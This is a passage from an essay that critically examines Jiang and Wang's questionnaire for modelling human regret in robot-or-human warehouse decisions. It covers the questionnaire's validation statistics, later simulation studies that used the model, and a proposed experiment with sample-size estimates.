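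Jiang and Wang expected this to feel natural, because people express preferences in words more easily than in calculations. To reduce mental effort, they placed the robot's scale on the left, the human's on the right and the equality scale between them, with higher ratings further up the screen. Although none of the three principles requires it, the ratings also let people show that a preference is weak, which a choice alone would not show.

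But three ratings take more work than one choice. They also depart from compatibility, because the title calls for a choice, as in the warehouse, and participants give ratings instead.

Jiang and Wang present their remaining decisions, about the sequence of problems, as precautions against known biases. They kept the worst outcome nearly constant, at 90% or 100% of the largest loss, to avoid a range effect. The order of the rows in their table achieves this while linking each value of Q to the next. Real warehouses stock both cheap and expensive goods, however, so the questionnaire cannot show whether a person who risks a $200 vase would treat a $2 jar the same way. The largest loss was also personal, an amount each participant had said they would significantly regret losing, whereas in the warehouse the company would normally pay for the breakage.

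To counter anchoring, they approached each indifference point from both sides and averaged the results. As with the rising and falling series of offers, averaging does not remove a bias that both directions share, which here could be a general distrust of robots.

### Fourteen students and 100 problems

Jiang and Wang tested the questionnaire on 14 graduate students in mechanical engineering at Clemson University and paid each $10 regardless of their answers. They excluded two students as outliers but did not say how they identified them. After a practice round, the students worked through ten modules of ten problems in a session of about an hour and a half. Each student gave three ratings per problem, or 300 in total.

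Eight modules, one for each row of the table, supplied the data for each student's model. If a student had not reached indifference after ten problems, the researchers used the last probability shown, which adds another source of error. The other two modules tested the model. Both contained the same ten problems, and students answered one module halfway through the session and the other at the end.

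| Measure | Average of 12 students | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted the student's answer | 76.67% | 11.35 points |
| Student gave the same answer both times | 71.67% | 20.38 points |
| Model predicted the answer, counting only repeated answers that agreed | 91.85% | 9.24 points |

Jiang and Wang found no significant difference between the first two figures and concluded that the model predicts people's answers about as well as people reproduce their own. They inferred that the questionnaire was well designed, because "bad design of HCI [human-computer interface] can hardly generate a satisfactory model".

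The researchers also checked whether people used the ratings as fuzzy set theory suggests. Ratings of "equally liking" should peak when the model's e is near zero and fall off on both sides in a triangular shape. For nine of the twelve students, the plotted ratings looked roughly triangular, though with a lot of scatter. This is weak support, because the researchers had used the same ratings to find the points where e is zero, so some kind of peak there was likely with any reasonable scale.

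### Does a good prediction show a good questionnaire?

The 77% accuracy rules out some failures, since no model could have reached it if the students had answered at random or not understood the screen. But the comparison with the students' own repeated answers makes the result look better than it is.

When a student answers the same problem in two different ways, the model can match at most one of the answers. One student repeated only 30% of their answers, which limits the model to 65% accuracy for that student, while a student who repeats 90% allows up to 95%. Jiang and Wang report a correlation of 0.79 between the students' consistency and the model's accuracy, and this limit alone would produce much of it. A model's accuracy can also exceed the students' repeat agreement. With 71.67% agreement, the test-retest formula puts the highest possible accuracy in predicting single answers at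 about 83%. With only 12 students, the results are also compatible with an average model accuracy anywhere from 3 percentage points below their repeat agreement to 13 above it.

The 91.85% comes from easier problems. People tend to repeat an answer when one option is clearly better, and almost any model gets those cases right. If the worker costs $20 and the robot has an even chance of breaking something worth $200, most people will call the worker both times, and a rule based on average cost would predict that. For the student with 30% agreement, the model predicted every consistent answer correctly, but there were only three.

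Jiang and Wang do not report how often a simpler rule, choosing the option with the better expected value, would have predicted the same answers. Since the screen displayed the expected values, that rule might have done very well, in which case regret would have added little to the prediction.

A more basic problem is that the same screen produced the data for both fitting and testing the model. Suppose the comparison block makes people more sensitive to large differences. The fitted Q will include this extra sensitivity, people will show it again in the test modules, and the model will predict their answers correctly. But the model could be wrong in the warehouse, where there is no such block. A fault that affects every answer equally can even improve predictions by making people's answers more alike.

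### Later work with the model

In their 2018 paper, Jiang and Wang did not test whether the model improves collaboration between people and robots, which they left to future work. They and their colleagues have since used the model in several simulations.

*Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) simulated ten robots searching 1,000 cells for 100 objects. Each robot could trust its own sensor or ask a human operator, who was always right. One version of the robots used preferences fitted to a single student from the 2018 experiment, and the other used expected values. In the first condition, the sensors were right 70% of the time and the penalty for asking was small. In the second, they were right 50% of the time and the penalty was large.

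| | Cheap help: regret model | Cheap help: expected value | Expensive help: regret model | Expensive help: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 100% | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Times the operator helped | 970 | 349 | 44 | 134 |
| Duration in steps | 385 | 168 | 58 | 72 |

With the regret model, the robot asked for more help when the penalty for asking was low and less when it was high, much as the theory predicts. Whether this is an improvement depends on the value of the operator's time, because each additional object found in the low-penalty condition took about 18 additional calls for help. Jiang and Wang argue that an operator would find these decisions more acceptable, but no operator took part.

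In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) applied the model to drivers stuck behind a slow car, who can change lanes and risk a collision or stay behind it and lose time. They collected one person's decisions in a driving simulator, which is closer to the real decision than a screen of bar charts. The model matched 83.33% of those decisions, but they had fitted it to those same decisions.

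In this model, the weight of a difference d is

q(d) = σ₁ sinh(σ₂d) + σ₃d,

where the second term is a straight line and the first, which stands for regret, bends upwards as d grows. With the values Chen and colleagues report for their driver (10.18, 0.113 and 0.511), q(0.5) is 0.831 and q(1) is 1.664. Doubling the difference multiplies its weight by 2.002, so the curve is practically straight and this driver shows almost no regret in the theory's sense. The way the driver weights probabilities does nearly all the work. An even chance of changing lanes safely, for example, gets a weight of less than 2%.

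A self-driving car that used the model to avoid unsafe moves had no collisions in training, compared with 129 in 1,500 runs for a car without it. But the other cars in the simulation also followed the fitted model, so the result does not show how well the model predicts what real drivers do.

Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search*, returned to the queue of robots waiting for help, again in simulation, with data from three people in an earlier study. Mbagna Nanko's thesis (2025), *Decision Field Theory for Human-Multi-robot Collaboration*, which Wang supervised, instead uses a theory in which preferences fluctuate over time, which would explain why people give inconsistent answers under stress or uncertainty. The theory suits the 2018 data, in which the students changed more than a quarter of their answers within one session.

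All of this work concerns what a machine can do with a model of human decisions. It does not address whether a different screen would have led to a different model.

### An experiment that could test the screen

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of the questionnaire, with or without the comparison block and with or without the expected values. Each person would then make similar decisions in a realistic warehouse simulation without charts, where part of their pay depends on the costs. The model fitted to their questionnaire answers would have to predict these decisions better than the expected-value rule does. A fifth group could simply choose "Robot" or "Human", which would show whether the three ratings are worth the effort.

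The number of people needed depends on how much the model's accuracy varies between them. For a comparison of two average accuracies, the usual formula is

n = 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation)² / (difference to detect)²,

where n is the number of people on each side and 7.84 again gives 80% power. With the 11.35 points Jiang and Wang found, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 21 people on each side, and a five-point difference about 81. Since everyone in the four groups counts in both comparisons, 162 people could test both the block and the expected values for a five-point effect. Decisions in a simulated warehouse may vary more than answers on a screen, so it would be wise to recruit more.

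The researchers should compare the fitted curves as well as the predictions. If Q bends more among people who saw the comparison block, the block created some of the regret that the questionnaire seemed to measure. If neither the curves nor the predictions differ enough to matter, the designer can remove the block to give people less to read.
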